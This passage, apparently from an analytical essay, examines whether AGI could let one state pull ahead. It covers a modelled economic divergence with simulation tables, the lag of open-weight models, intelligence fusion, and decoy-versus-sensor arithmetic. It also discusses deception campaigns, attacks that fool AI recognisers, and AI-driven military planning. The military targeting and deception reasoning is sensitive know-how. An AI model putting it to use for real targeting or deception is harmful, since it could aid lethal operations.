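dz/dt = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × (z − h)

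dh/dt = ψ + μ × y + λh × h

(λ and φ have nothing to do with the exponents in the idea production function.)

The technology gap widens if the leader has a head start in research (φ) and if it learns from using more AI than its rival (β). The deployment gap widens if the leader has a head start in adoption (ξ) and if better AI is easier to put to use (ρ). The hardware gap widens if the leader has a head start in building (ψ) and if it invests its extra income in chips and data centres (μ). The τ term applies only when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap, and stands for AI that the leader wants to use but has no chips to run. The leader learns nothing from AI that it can't run, so in that case h replaces z in the first equation.

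The three λ terms describe how each gap changes on its own. Followers normally copy the leader, so λ is negative and the gap shrinks. If λ is −0.14, for example, the gap halves in about five years. Sytsma assumes that λz and λh are always negative but allows λx to be positive. The AI gap then grows, because better AI helps the leader improve its AI further, as in the research loop.

A lead can also grow when λx is negative. The leader learns by deploying AI, and the better AI lets it deploy more, a loop Sytsma calls the development flywheel. The lead grows if β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are each 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the gap closes. If they are each 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gap widens, even though both gaps would have closed without this loop.

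Hardware creates another feedback loop. A chip shortage holds the leader back at first. But the leader is richer, so it can build chips and data centres faster, deploy more AI, learn from using it and become richer still. Eventually the shortage protects its lead, because the follower can't afford to keep up.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the right values for these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In half of them, factories and other ordinary capital adjusted quickly to the new technology, and in the rest slowly. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The results after 20 years for the shortest and longest head starts were:

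| Head start | Capital adjusts | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below a hundredfold | Leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | slowly | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | quickly | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months | slowly | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | quickly | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the gap closed, but it made extreme gaps more common. Slow investment delayed the extreme gaps but didn't stop the rivals from diverging. Starting from parity, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a hundredfold gap in 20 years. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, that spending would be ten times the follower's annual output.

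AI progress was self-reinforcing (a positive λx) in 96 per cent of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach it, and the rest usually took longer. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached the gap through hardware reinvestment and only two through the flywheel alone, because a leader that deployed AI very quickly usually ran short of chips.

Sytsma then reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap, this time letting the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. One response was "full-stack denial", a package of tight controls on chips, supply chains and infrastructure. The strong version kept the gap below a hundredfold in 92.8 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 11.5 per cent of the cases with it. Keeping the leader's AI out of other countries, by means such as technical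 standards and procurement rules, did so in 19.3 and 0.8 per cent of cases respectively. When strong denial began earlier, it prevented a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

### How much the ranges decide

These percentages are shares of the assumptions that Sytsma sampled, not probabilities, and he says that the analysis is not a forecast. The range for λx matters most. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5 per cent of the draws were positive, which means they assumed self-reinforcing AI progress. Given his other ranges, a positive λx always makes the rivals diverge. His totals imply that about 78 per cent of the runs with self-reinforcement reached a hundredfold gap, and about 5 per cent of the others did. If only a tenth of the draws had assumed self-reinforcement, about 13 per cent of all runs would have reached a hundredfold gap, instead of 51 per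 cent.

The equations also produce extreme gaps easily. Gaps are expressed in logarithms, so when λx is positive, the logarithm of a lead grows exponentially. If λx is 0.25, the middle of its positive range, a 10 per cent lead in technology becomes more than a millionfold lead in 20 years, even with no other loop operating. Sytsma acknowledges that such gaps would level off at a large but finite size if followers copied harder the further they fell behind.

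The top of the λx range comes from three guesses. Sytsma assumes that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the leader's speed-up stays out of the follower's reach. Together these imply that the leader's technology pulls ahead by roughly 65 to 70 per cent a year. But the model appears to multiply λx by the existing gap, so once the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, it pulls away faster than the guesses imply.

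There is no historical evidence for β or ρ, so Sytsma lets each vary between 0 and 1. At their average of 0.5, the flywheel overcomes even the fastest rates of copying in his ranges, unless hardware runs short. His ranges therefore favour divergence even without self-improving AI.

Many of the divergent runs also ended with only a modest gap. In each group, between a sixth and three-eighths of the runs stayed below a hundredfold gap, and in those the leader ended up on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. That is close to today's ratio between the American and Chinese economies, by Davidson's rounded figures.

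The results on denial also need care, because the strong package lowers λx by 0.06, while positive values of λx run up to 0.5. In most self-reinforcing cases, then, the package can't make λx negative. The low success rate shows, unsurprisingly, that a modest intervention fails against a strong feedback loop, and a harsher one might do better. The 92.8 per cent figure comes from only about 80 runs. A country with a fifth of its rival's income also probably couldn't cut the rival off from chips unless it or its allies controlled a step in chipmaking that the rival couldn't replace, such as lithography.

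The model leaves out trade between the blocs, apart from capital flows, and alliances that weaker countries might form. When Sytsma relaxes the assumption that AI can do every job, extra AI adds less to income and the feedback weakens, though it may not disappear. The model does show convincingly that a country could widen its lead without self-improving AI, by learning from use and reinvesting its income. This would probably take longer and leave rivals more time to react.

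### Countries that caught up, and countries that didn't

Historically, early leads have sometimes grown and sometimes shrunk. Japan, South Korea and China all grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology others had developed. A chart in Davidson's Forethought essay shows output per person in Japan and South Korea close to the American level by 2022, and China's at over a third of it.

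In 1800 Mali's output per person was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries, found that new inventions now reach poor countries much sooner than they used to. The internet reached them about six years after it reached rich countries. But the gap between how intensively rich and poor countries use a technology after it arrives has grown.

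A poor country might get the same AGI as a rich one within months and still lack the electricity and machinery to use it widely. Robots also save less money where wages are low. China has the factories, engineers and savings that Mali lacks, so past cases of countries catching up are a much better guide to China's chances of catching the United States than to Mali's. They are still an imperfect guide for China, because no past leader could multiply its research workforce by adding computer chips.

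### Four to seven months behind

For today's AI, the most useful measure of how fast followers copy leaders is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which companies run on their own servers. The lag might be very different with AGI. Several of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A country with enough chips can run open-weight models even if it has no AI laboratory of its own, so for now it doesn't have to be further behind than the best of these models.

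Epoch AI at first found an average lag of three months on its general capability index. The lag was four months for January to May 2026, and Epoch AI says in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Measured in index points, the gap was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI.

Followers are further behind on some skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and found a lag of about seven months on a test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture. These tests measure different things, so the figures don't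 show that the lag is growing.

The lag measures how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now, not how long the followers will need to reach the present frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) found that in June, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model 3.4 months older. Both scored 51 on the index the paper used, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

The true lag may be longer. Developers can tune models to well-known public tests, and private tests have shown a gap nearly twice as large. Companies may also use their best models internally for months before releasing them. However, the followers' models are good enough to be useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks behind Anthropic's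 rapid revenue growth. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and their firm sells analysis of the AI industry.

Suppose that a follower's whole economy, and not just its AI, stayed a few months behind on the same growth path. The leader's output relative to the follower's would then be:

| Time for output to double | With a lag of 4 months | With a lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 23 years (growth of 3% a year) | 1.01 | 1.02 |
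| 1 year | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 months | 4 | 11 |
| 1 month | 16 | 128 |

Binder estimates that an automated economy would double in size every year. At that rate, a state with a seven-month lead would be 50 per cent richer than an otherwise equal rival, which is a large advantage but well short of domination. A hundredfold advantage would require output to double about every month with the same lead, or a lead of more than six years with yearly doubling.

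A country could lag the leader by years if it lacks hardware. It can copy a model in an afternoon, but it may take years to build the chips, power stations and robots needed to use it. To stay ahead of a rival with more factories, a leader would therefore have to use its better AI to build factories and robots of its own during the months its AI lead lasts.

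## Intelligence fusion: making one picture from many sources

Intelligence fusion means combining reports from many sensors and sources into one estimate of what is where and what it means. AGI could help with intelligence sooner than with most physical work, because the major powers already own satellites, radars and listening posts that collect more than their analysts can study, while robots and factories might take years to build. Fusion long predates AI. NDU Press (2026) notes that in the Second World War, the rules and information flows that developed around radar mattered as much to Britain's air defences as radar itself.

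*Fighting with Data* (US Army War College Press, 2026) describes older command systems in which staffs collect, correlate and interpret reports by hand, one step after another. AI-enabled systems shift much of this work to machines. AGI could take over nearly all the rest, but a clear picture also depends on having the right information, and the enemy will try to keep a state from getting it.

### From sensor to commander

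Intelligence collection depends mainly on hardware. AGI could decide faster where to point a camera, for example by sending a drone within seconds to check a suspicious radar signal. But if satellites can see a road for only ten minutes in every hour, a missile launcher that needs 40 minutes to reach its next hiding place can travel unseen, however good the analysis is. Some secrets never reach a sensor because they exist only in conversation or in a leader's head. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) argues that human spies will still matter.

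Human labour is a much tighter limit on studying what the sensors collect. Suppose a country intercepts 100,000 hours of foreign phone calls a day. Listening to each call once would take 12,500 linguists working eight-hour days, and analysts who can hear only a sample have to guess in advance which calls matter. A state with AGI could translate and read everything it intercepted, because 12,500 is about 1 per cent of the AI workers that the Colossus 2 data centre could run on the low estimate given earlier.

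Detection means picking out the few important things, such as a launcher in a satellite image. In 2021 the Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* rated AI as better and much faster than people at finding items in a cluttered background, though easy to fool. AGI could add some common sense, for example by flagging a milk lorry as suspicious because it has been parked beside a generator in a forest for three days.

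Analysts have to work out which reports concern the same object. Suppose a drone films a lorry, a radio receiver locates a transmitter two kilometres away five minutes later, and a villager reports seeing a vehicle. If analysts match these reports wrongly, they will count one vehicle where there are three, or three where there is one. People can compare only a limited number of reports and often work from summaries. AGI could compare every new report with all the earlier ones, including those in other languages.

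Tracking means estimating where each object is now and where it is going. A vehicle travelling at 40 kilometres an hour that disappears for 15 minutes could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After half an hour the area is four times as large. AGI could narrow the search by working out which roads the vehicle can use, where it has stopped before and when it will need fuel. A good human analyst can do this for a few vehicles, and AGI might do it for thousands at once.

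Judging intent is harder, because the same tanks could be there for an exercise or an invasion. Suppose analysts think an invasion has a 10 per cent chance and an exercise 90 per cent. They then see new fuel depots, which they would expect before 90 per cent of invasions but only 30 per cent of exercises. The chance of invasion rises to 25 per cent. If they also see supplies of blood, which they would expect before 60 per cent of invasions and 5 per cent of exercises, the chance rises to 80 per cent.

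Busy analysts may settle on one explanation and stop looking. AGI could assign a separate team of AI analysts to each hypothesis and have them search for the evidence that would best distinguish between them. But copies of the same model might all make the same mistake, and a bluffing enemy could fake that evidence, for example by sending blood supplies to its troops as if preparing for a real attack. The Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day* describes how the Romans at Cannae could see nearly all of Hannibal's army but misread what he meant to do with it, and suffered a catastrophic defeat.

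Finally, the estimate has to reach someone who can use it. Officials have limited time to read, and secrecy rules keep some reports from the people who need them. AGI could write a different summary for each reader, leave out what that reader isn't cleared to see and answer follow-up questions. Corn (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, doubts whether people can keep pace with information produced at machine speed. Even with a good picture, officials could still make poor decisions.

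### A hundred launchers among a million vehicles

Suppose a region contains a million vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. An analyst who spent ten seconds on each vehicle would need almost 350 eight-hour days to check them all, and most would have moved by then. An automatic detector could do it in minutes. If it finds 99 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of other vehicles, it produces 99 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only one alert in eleven is real, because other vehicles outnumber launchers by about 10,000 to one.

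A second sensor of a different kind, such as a radio receiver, can solve this problem. There is about one launcher for every 10,000 other vehicles. A launcher is 990 times as likely as an ordinary vehicle to set off the detector (0.99 ÷ 0.001), so an alert raises the odds that a vehicle is a launcher to about 1 to 10. If the second sensor has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first's, a second alert multiplies the odds by 990 again, to about 98 to 1.

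Now suppose the enemy adds 500 decoys that set off both sensors as often as real launchers do. The sensors flag 490 of them, and only about one alert in six is real. More sensors of these kinds wouldn't help, because they would react to launchers and decoys alike and still flag five decoys for every launcher.

| Situation | Launchers flagged | Ordinary vehicles flagged | Decoys flagged | Alerts that are real |
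|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 1,000 | none present | 9% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | none present | 99% |
| Two sensors, 500 decoys | 98 | 1 | 490 | 17% |
| Three sensors, 500 decoys, the third sensor rejecting 90% of decoys | 97 | 0 | 49 | 66% |
| The same three sensors, 5,000 decoys | 97 | 0 | 490 | 17% |

If a commander fired 100 missiles at random among the alerts in the third row, only about 17 would hit launchers, even if every missile hit what it was aimed at. Decoys also reveal where the shooter is by drawing fire, as Finabel (2025), a body that helps European armies work together, points out.

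The last two rows show how the contest might continue. The finder buys a sensor that can identify most decoys, and the hider then needs ten times as many decoys to offset it. The outcome depends partly on whether sensors or decoys are cheaper, so a country with large factories could do well at hiding even with slightly worse AI.

This example makes generous assumptions for both sides. Two sensors rarely make fully independent mistakes. If a tenth of the vehicles that fool the first sensor, such as long tankers, also fool the second, about 100 false alarms remain and only half of the alerts are real. But few decoys behave exactly like launchers. A real launcher has a crew, needs fuel and leaves ruts in soft ground. AGI could follow every vehicle for weeks and notice that nobody refuelled some of them, so the enemy would have to fake a plausible history for each decoy as well as its appearance.

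### Deception when thinking is free

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND study by Burdette and six co-authors (2026), examines the contest between hiding and finding, along with three others: quantity against quality, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. As ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains, the study is about what happens to warfare once AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck. This makes it more relevant to AGI than most work on military AI. It covers what would still be difficult after that point, but not how a military would get there.

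Burdette and his co-authors expect the contest between hiding and finding to stay open. According to Homeland Security Newswire, which reprinted their main findings, AI will improve finding by quickly fusing intelligence from a growing number of sensors. But armed forces can respond with more sophisticated deception, which AI can also help to run. Their claim is more modest than a prediction that hiders will win, and it depends on armed forces paying for the decoys and training.

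The main tool would be what the RAND study calls a "fog of war machine", software that plans deception as a continuous campaign. ScienceBlog describes how the software might coordinate swarms of decoys, move troops while satellites are out of view, generate false radio traffic and sometimes reveal real units to add to the confusion. The term comes from *Military Deception* (Geist and Blumenthal, 2019). Edward Geist also co-wrote the RAND study, so the two works aren't independent support for the idea.

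Geist and Blumenthal argue that the hider starts with better data. An army can record its own tanks from every angle and learn exactly how they look to a radar, while its enemy has to learn from scattered and possibly faked observations. Software that detects fakes also needs genuine examples for comparison, and the hider can spoil these by mixing false signals into its real traffic. The hider may aim to make the enemy believe something specific, as when the Allies convinced Germany that they would land at Calais, or only to make the enemy's data too ambiguous for people or machines to interpret.

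Commanders have used deception sparingly despite these advantages. Geist and Blumenthal explain that it was often improvised, took resources from direct attacks and could be worse than useless if the enemy saw through it. AGI would help most with the planning. To fake a division of 10,000 soldiers who each send ten messages a day, a deception staff would have to write 100,000 believable messages daily, all consistent with each other. AGI could write them, but someone would still have to build the inflatable tanks and drive the transmitters around.

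The hider would also have to guess which sensors the enemy had and how the enemy's software combined their data, and it might not learn whether the deception had worked until fighting began.

### What a hard problem proves

ScienceBlog gives a mathematical reason to expect deception to work, which is that information fusion is "NP-hard". A fast method that solved every case of an NP-hard problem exactly, where "fast" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems. Researchers have looked for such methods for decades without finding any. Most computer scientists think none exist, though nobody has proved it.

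The hard part is matching reports to objects. If two sensors each report 20 vehicles, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to pair the reports (20 × 19 × 18 and so on), but programs can find the best pairing quickly without trying them all. With three sensors, there are about 6 × 10^36 combinations, and a computer that checked a billion billion of them a second would need about 190 billion years. No known method finds the best combination quickly in every case. *Machine Learning Methods for Data Association in Multi-Object Tracking* (2018) states that the problem is NP-hard with three or more sets of reports.

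This applies to finding the exact best answer in the worst case. An army needs only an answer that is good enough for the situation it faces, and three sensors watching vehicles spread across a desert will rarely produce a worst case. *On Communication-Efficient Multisensor Track Association via Measurement Transformation (Extended Version)* (2023) describes an approximate method whose running time grows at most with the cube of the number of reports. With a thousand times the computing power, it could handle ten times as many reports. By contrast, *A Multi-Layer K-means Approach for Multi-Sensor Data Pattern Recognition in Multi-Target Localization* (2017) notes that the computation required by another standard method grows exponentially with the number of targets. If each extra target doubled the work, a thousandfold increase in computing power would allow only ten more targets.

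NP-hardness does limit AGI, because greater intelligence doesn't make every case easy. Approximate methods sometimes give wrong answers, and Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a fog of war machine could search for situations that cause these errors. It would need to know a lot about the enemy's software, and the enemy could protect itself by comparing the results of several different methods. Choosing the best arrangement of decoys can also be a hard optimisation problem, so the hider may have to settle for an approximation.

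The decoy example gives a better reason to doubt that AGI would see everything. Once two sensors have flagged 98 launchers and 490 identical-looking decoys, no amount of computing power could tell them apart from that data alone. As ScienceBlog summarises the RAND study, even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have. The side looking for the launchers needs a new observation, such as a photograph of the crew or a tap on their phones. AGI could work out which observation would be most useful, but a sensor would have to make it.

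### The case for a transparent battlefield

In *Hyperwar*, an extract from his book on AI and power, Scharre expects AI to make battlefields more transparent and armies harder to hide. He agrees that this will make camouflage, deception and decoys more valuable. Corn quotes a stronger prediction from Christian Brose of the weapons company Anduril, that "there will be nowhere to hide". Small Wars Journal's *Train to Lie* (2026) argues that drones and other sensors have already made traditional ways of hiding insufficient, and that the US Army should train small units in deception.

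Believers in transparency can argue that a hider has to fool every sensor all the time, while a finder may need only one mistake. This matters most for forces that must stay hidden for years, and less for a deception before an invasion, which might have to last only a few weeks. Size also matters, because a country can build fake launchers much more cheaply than a fake shipyard or aircraft carrier. AGI would probably expose large ships, depots and columns of tanks well before it exposed small vehicles in forests. Missing two launchers in a hundred might be acceptable in a conventional war but disastrous if those two carried nuclear missiles.

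Researchers have shown that carefully designed patterns can stop AI from recognising an object, but RAND found in 2022 that such attacks pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The attacks require detailed knowledge of the enemy's system, and combining several types of sensor reduces the risk further. However, the study found that other techniques were often cheaper, more practical and more effective, so an army may not need these patterns if nets, smoke and dummies work better.

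Earlier predictions of a transparent battlefield have a poor record. *The Illusion of Transparency* recalls that more than a century ago Giulio Douhet, an early theorist of air power, expected aircraft to end hiding on the battlefield. Around 2000, according to Geist and Blumenthal, Admiral Bill Owens predicted that American commanders would soon see "everything of military significance in the combat zone", which they still can't do. But these failures are weak evidence about AGI, because in the past nobody could study all the data that the sensors collected, and AGI might be able to.

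AGI would help a state see through deception most when its rival lacked similar AI. Human planners would find it very hard to keep thousands of decoys and messages consistent enough to fool a state that could examine all of them. If the rival had similar AI and enough decoys, this advantage would be much smaller. A state ahead in AI might therefore get its clearest picture of the enemy early, before the enemy had learned to use AI for deception.

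### Fusion systems in use

Today's systems show how large the backlog of unread data is, but not how well AGI would clear it. Corn, a former lawyer for US Cyber Command, says the Pentagon started Project Maven, its programme for analysing images and other intelligence with AI, because of data overload. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military now uses the Maven Smart System for many tasks, including targeting decisions in the Iran conflict. Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI systems that guide work from logistics to cyber operations. The article says such tools are spreading because militaries believe they work, which is weaker evidence than published error rates would be. The lack of error rates makes it especially hard to compare the United States with China, because knowing what Chinese systems are for doesn't tell us how often they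 are right.

Ukrainian systems such as Delta process more than 600,000 reports of enemy locations a month, or about one every four seconds, according to Issues in Science and Technology. If an analyst took five minutes to check each report, the work would occupy more than 300 people full time. Many of the reports may concern the same tank, so the number of reports does not show how many enemy positions there are.

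The magazine also describes a hypothetical case in which Delta and Kropyva, a separate targeting program, use the same data but mark different enemy positions as the most urgent target. Neither program explains its choice, and the commander has minutes to decide. AGI might be able to explain its reasoning and find the cause of the disagreement, but the commander would still need a way to check that the explanation was true.

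An AI error nearly caused an international incident, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A system with access to intercepted signals and public data led American analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and the US military almost boarded it. Such cargoes are rare, as launchers are, so most alerts could be false. If one ship in 10,000 carried nuclear components and the system was as accurate as the single detector in the launcher example, only about one alert in eleven would be right. Boarding the other ten ships could do far more diplomatic damage than firing at ten decoys.

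Adding public and commercial data makes these systems more useful but also lets enemies feed them false information. War on the Rocks warns that American AI platforms could base recommendations on synthetic content and urges the military to use AI agents to filter it out. If AGI made convincing fakes very easy to produce, public photographs and posts might become nearly useless as evidence. States would then rely more on sensors they controlled themselves, which would favour countries with their own satellites. For now, cheap commercial tools also help weaker states. Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases, which are large, fixed and hard to imitate with decoys.

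## Automated planning and command: what faster decisions buy

Once commanders know where the enemy is, they have to decide what to do and then get thousands of people to do it. In most armed forces, a staff of officers draws up the plans and orders. AGI could do much of that work in minutes, but it would help a state win only if slow or poor decisions had been holding its forces back.

### What a staff does

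Suppose a general tells the staff to take a town by Friday. The officers first work out what that requires, a step the US military calls mission analysis. They then draw up a few courses of action, such as attacking from the north or surrounding the town, and play out how the enemy might respond to each. The general picks one, and the staff writes orders for where every unit must be and when. Meanwhile, logistics officers check that there is enough fuel, ammunition and transport.

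AGI could do nearly all of this, and it could produce many more plans than people can. Suppose a human staff has time to develop three plans, and the quality of plans is spread evenly from 0 to 100. The best of three plans scores 75 on average, the best of ten scores 91 and the best of a hundred scores 99. The gains shrink quickly, and they depend on recognising the best plan. If the simulation used to compare plans treats a swamp as dry ground, it will score plans that cross the swamp too highly, and a hundred plans are more likely than three to include one.

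*How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that a senior US Air Force official predicts AI will transform military wargames. But planners have little combat data to check their simulations against. *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes training AI on highly simplified attacks against air defences, in which the simulated strike aircraft learned to work with jammers and decoys. It notes that air forces have flown very few real missions of this kind and that nearly all of them succeeded, so an AI has hardly any failures to learn from. AGI might need fewer examples, as people do, but it couldn't observe how a rival's air defences performed in a war before that war happened.

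The gains in logistics are more certain. A column of 1,500 vehicles spaced 50 metres apart is 75 kilometres long, and at 25 kilometres an hour it takes three hours to pass a crossroads. A staff that could schedule the same vehicles over three roads without causing jams would cut the passing time to one hour. Better planning can therefore save some travelling time as well as planning time.

### Saving two days

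In the following example, AI cuts the time needed to plan an attack from two days to one hour, and everything else takes as long as before.

| Stage | Human staff | AI staff |
|---|---|---|
| Making the plan | 48 hours | 1 hour |
| Sending orders and briefing units | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Moving troops and supplies into place | 120 hours | 120 hours |
| Fighting | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Total | 252 hours | 205 hours |

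Cutting planning time by 98 per cent shortens the operation by only 19 per cent. The saving could be even smaller, because armies often start moving before the plan is complete. If the troops and supplies set off immediately, they still need 120 hours to get into place, so the attack starts no sooner with the AI staff.

*Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) compares an army with AI agents to a chess player who makes three moves for each of the opponent's. Tadross and Jonker write for Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. A chess move takes effect at once, but a division may need days to carry out a move. If each move takes 120 hours, a side that plans in one hour makes about seven moves in the same time that a side that plans in 48 hours makes five. With those planning times, the faster side would make three moves for each of its opponent's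 only if each move took less than a day.

Speed matters much more when an opportunity is about to pass. Suppose enemy tanks will reach a bridge in eight hours, and reserve troops need six hours to get there. If a staff takes three hours to redirect the troops, they will arrive an hour after the tanks. If an AI takes ten minutes, the troops will arrive almost two hours before the tanks.

Fast planning can also improve a decision, because the commander can wait for newer information. A plan that takes two days to make rests on two-day-old information about the enemy, unless the staff keeps revising it. If planning takes an hour, the commander can spend most of those two days watching the enemy and still give the order on time. Plans prepared in peacetime can go out of date too. Tadross and Jonker, who have a product to sell, claim that American operational plans take two years to write and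 are often obsolete by the time they are printed. If they are even roughly right, an AI that revised the plans every night would let the United States enter a war with a plan that matched where its ships were.

### Two roads and one defender

Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant portion of the time, because capable opponents learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker can take either of two roads, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. The attack succeeds if the road is unguarded and fails otherwise. If the defender chooses which road to guard by a secret coin toss, the attacker succeeds half the time whichever road it takes. Even the best possible planner can't improve on that, because there is no pattern to find.

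Weisiger's main historical example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would come, and they sent large forces into the Low Countries while it advanced through the Ardennes. If French and British generals had understood this sooner, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army. Weisiger writes that AGI might have identified the best gamble available, but it would still have been a gamble. Similarly, AGI might find the route through well-prepared defences with the fewest losses, but those losses could still be heavy.

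Real commanders are more predictable than a coin toss because they have habits and doctrines, and they tend to guard the road they would use themselves. If the defender guards the northern road 70 per cent of the time, an attacker who notices can go south and succeed 70 per cent of the time. This advantage adds up over a campaign. A side with a 50 per cent chance in each of nine separate battles has an even chance of winning most of them. At 60 per cent per battle, that chance rises to 73 per cent, and at 70 per cent it rises to 90 per cent. The French campaign also fits this objection, because the Allies made the move that German planners hoped for and were slow to correct it.

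A better planner might also change the available options. If AGI worked out how to get lorries over a mountain track, the defender would have three routes to cover and only enough troops for one, so the attacker would succeed two times in three even if the defender chose perfectly at random. If AGI instead found tactics that succeeded 30 per cent of the time against a guarded road, the attacker's chance of success with two roads would rise from 50 to 65 per cent. If intelligence fusion revealed which road the defender had chosen, choosing at random would no longer protect the defender.

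A defender with AGI could also randomise properly and look for the mountain track. Weisiger's argument is therefore stronger when both sides have AGI than when only one does, which is the situation that would matter most to the first country to get it. He adds that a newly deployed military AGI might have blind spots, since current AI solves hard problems and then makes basic mistakes. An enemy would have to find a blind spot before exploiting it, but if every unit relied on copies of the same model, the enemy could then exploit that blind spot in all of them.

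### What the platoon knows

According to ScienceBlog, Burdette and his co-authors expect in their RAND study of future warfare that militaries will keep using mission command, in which senior commanders set the aim and local units decide how to reach it. They also consider two extremes, neither of which they expect. In one, a single system at headquarters directs every unit, which a government might want if AGI could plan better than any general. In the other, swarms of machines make all their own decisions.

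The argument is that command is limited more by missing information than by a lack of thinking. A platoon beside a river can see that the bridge has cracked, while headquarters knows that the neighbouring brigade is retreating and that ammunition will run out on Thursday. Better reasoning in either place wouldn't supply the missing facts. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* describes AI alerting a Ukrainian officer to a possible artillery position in a ravine. The officer requests a strike at once, while analysts at headquarters are still studying the wider battle.

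If 1,000 units each sent headquarters one video stream of 5 megabits a second, the total would be 5 gigabits a second, over radio links that the enemy was trying to jam. AGI could partly solve this problem. A copy travelling with each unit could pick out the few facts that headquarters needed and, when the link failed, make a good guess at what orders the copy at headquarters would give. However, the largest models need more chips and power than a platoon can carry, so forward units might have to use weaker ones. CSIS, a Washington think tank, also warns that AI agents spread across many units can act in conflicting ways if they lack a common command logic (report republished by The Republic of Agora, 2025).

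Countries differ in how willing they are to let junior officers make decisions. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* suggests that Western armed forces may be well placed to use AI because they have a long tradition of decentralised decisions. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command* (2026) finds that some Chinese military researchers advocate mission command, although it conflicts with Beijing's preference for central political control. AGI might ease that conflict if China's leaders trusted an AI they had trained more than their junior officers. But AGI might also lead them to centralise further, and they would then suffer most when communications failed.

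### Who decides what a target is worth?

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information and "judgment" to mean deciding how much each outcome matters. Suppose an AI estimates an 80 per cent chance that a building contains a command post and a 10 per cent chance that bombing it would kill 30 civilians. Both estimates are predictions, while deciding whether to accept that risk requires judgment.

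Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that as machines make prediction easier, human judgment becomes more valuable, because decisions need both. They expect machines to do best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in logistics and administration. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but involve difficult judgments, so people and machines would need to work together. If the goal is clear but data are poor, an automated weapon may hit the wrong target. They expect people to keep the advantage in strategy and command, which usually have neither good data nor clear goals. Their *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) restates the argument and adds that war may not supply the good data and clear judgment that AI needs.

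Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about machine learning, which they explicitly distinguished from AGI. AGI could do much of what they call judgment. For example, staff officers regularly work out what a general would want in a case the general never mentioned, and AGI could do that about as well. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that a commander can automate a decision by specifying in advance what to do, but they think war is usually too varied for that. An AI that could ask the commander questions and generalise from the answers would need far fewer instructions.

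Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, applies the distinction to AGI and still concludes that judgment will remain human. He argues that goals, values and norms guide the whole cycle of decisions, and that computers don't care about any of them. But a lawyer can represent a client well without caring about the client's quarrel. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at approximately zero, so he is partly disputing whether AGI will exist rather than what it could do.

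His argument is stronger as a claim about authority. A government would want its own values to determine how many lives a town is worth, even if AGI could make a sensible choice. Suppose a force makes 10,000 decisions a day and its commander can personally consider 50. If AI makes the rest and misreads the commander's wishes in 1 per cent of cases, about 100 decisions a day will go against those wishes. Requiring human approval for more of the AI's decisions would slow decision-making somewhat.

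Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to change the problem once AI becomes good at solving it. A weaker army might avoid open battle and try to split the stronger side's alliance or make its voters doubt the war. Excellent battle plans would then have limited use, and the war could drag on.

### A 36 per cent improvement in something

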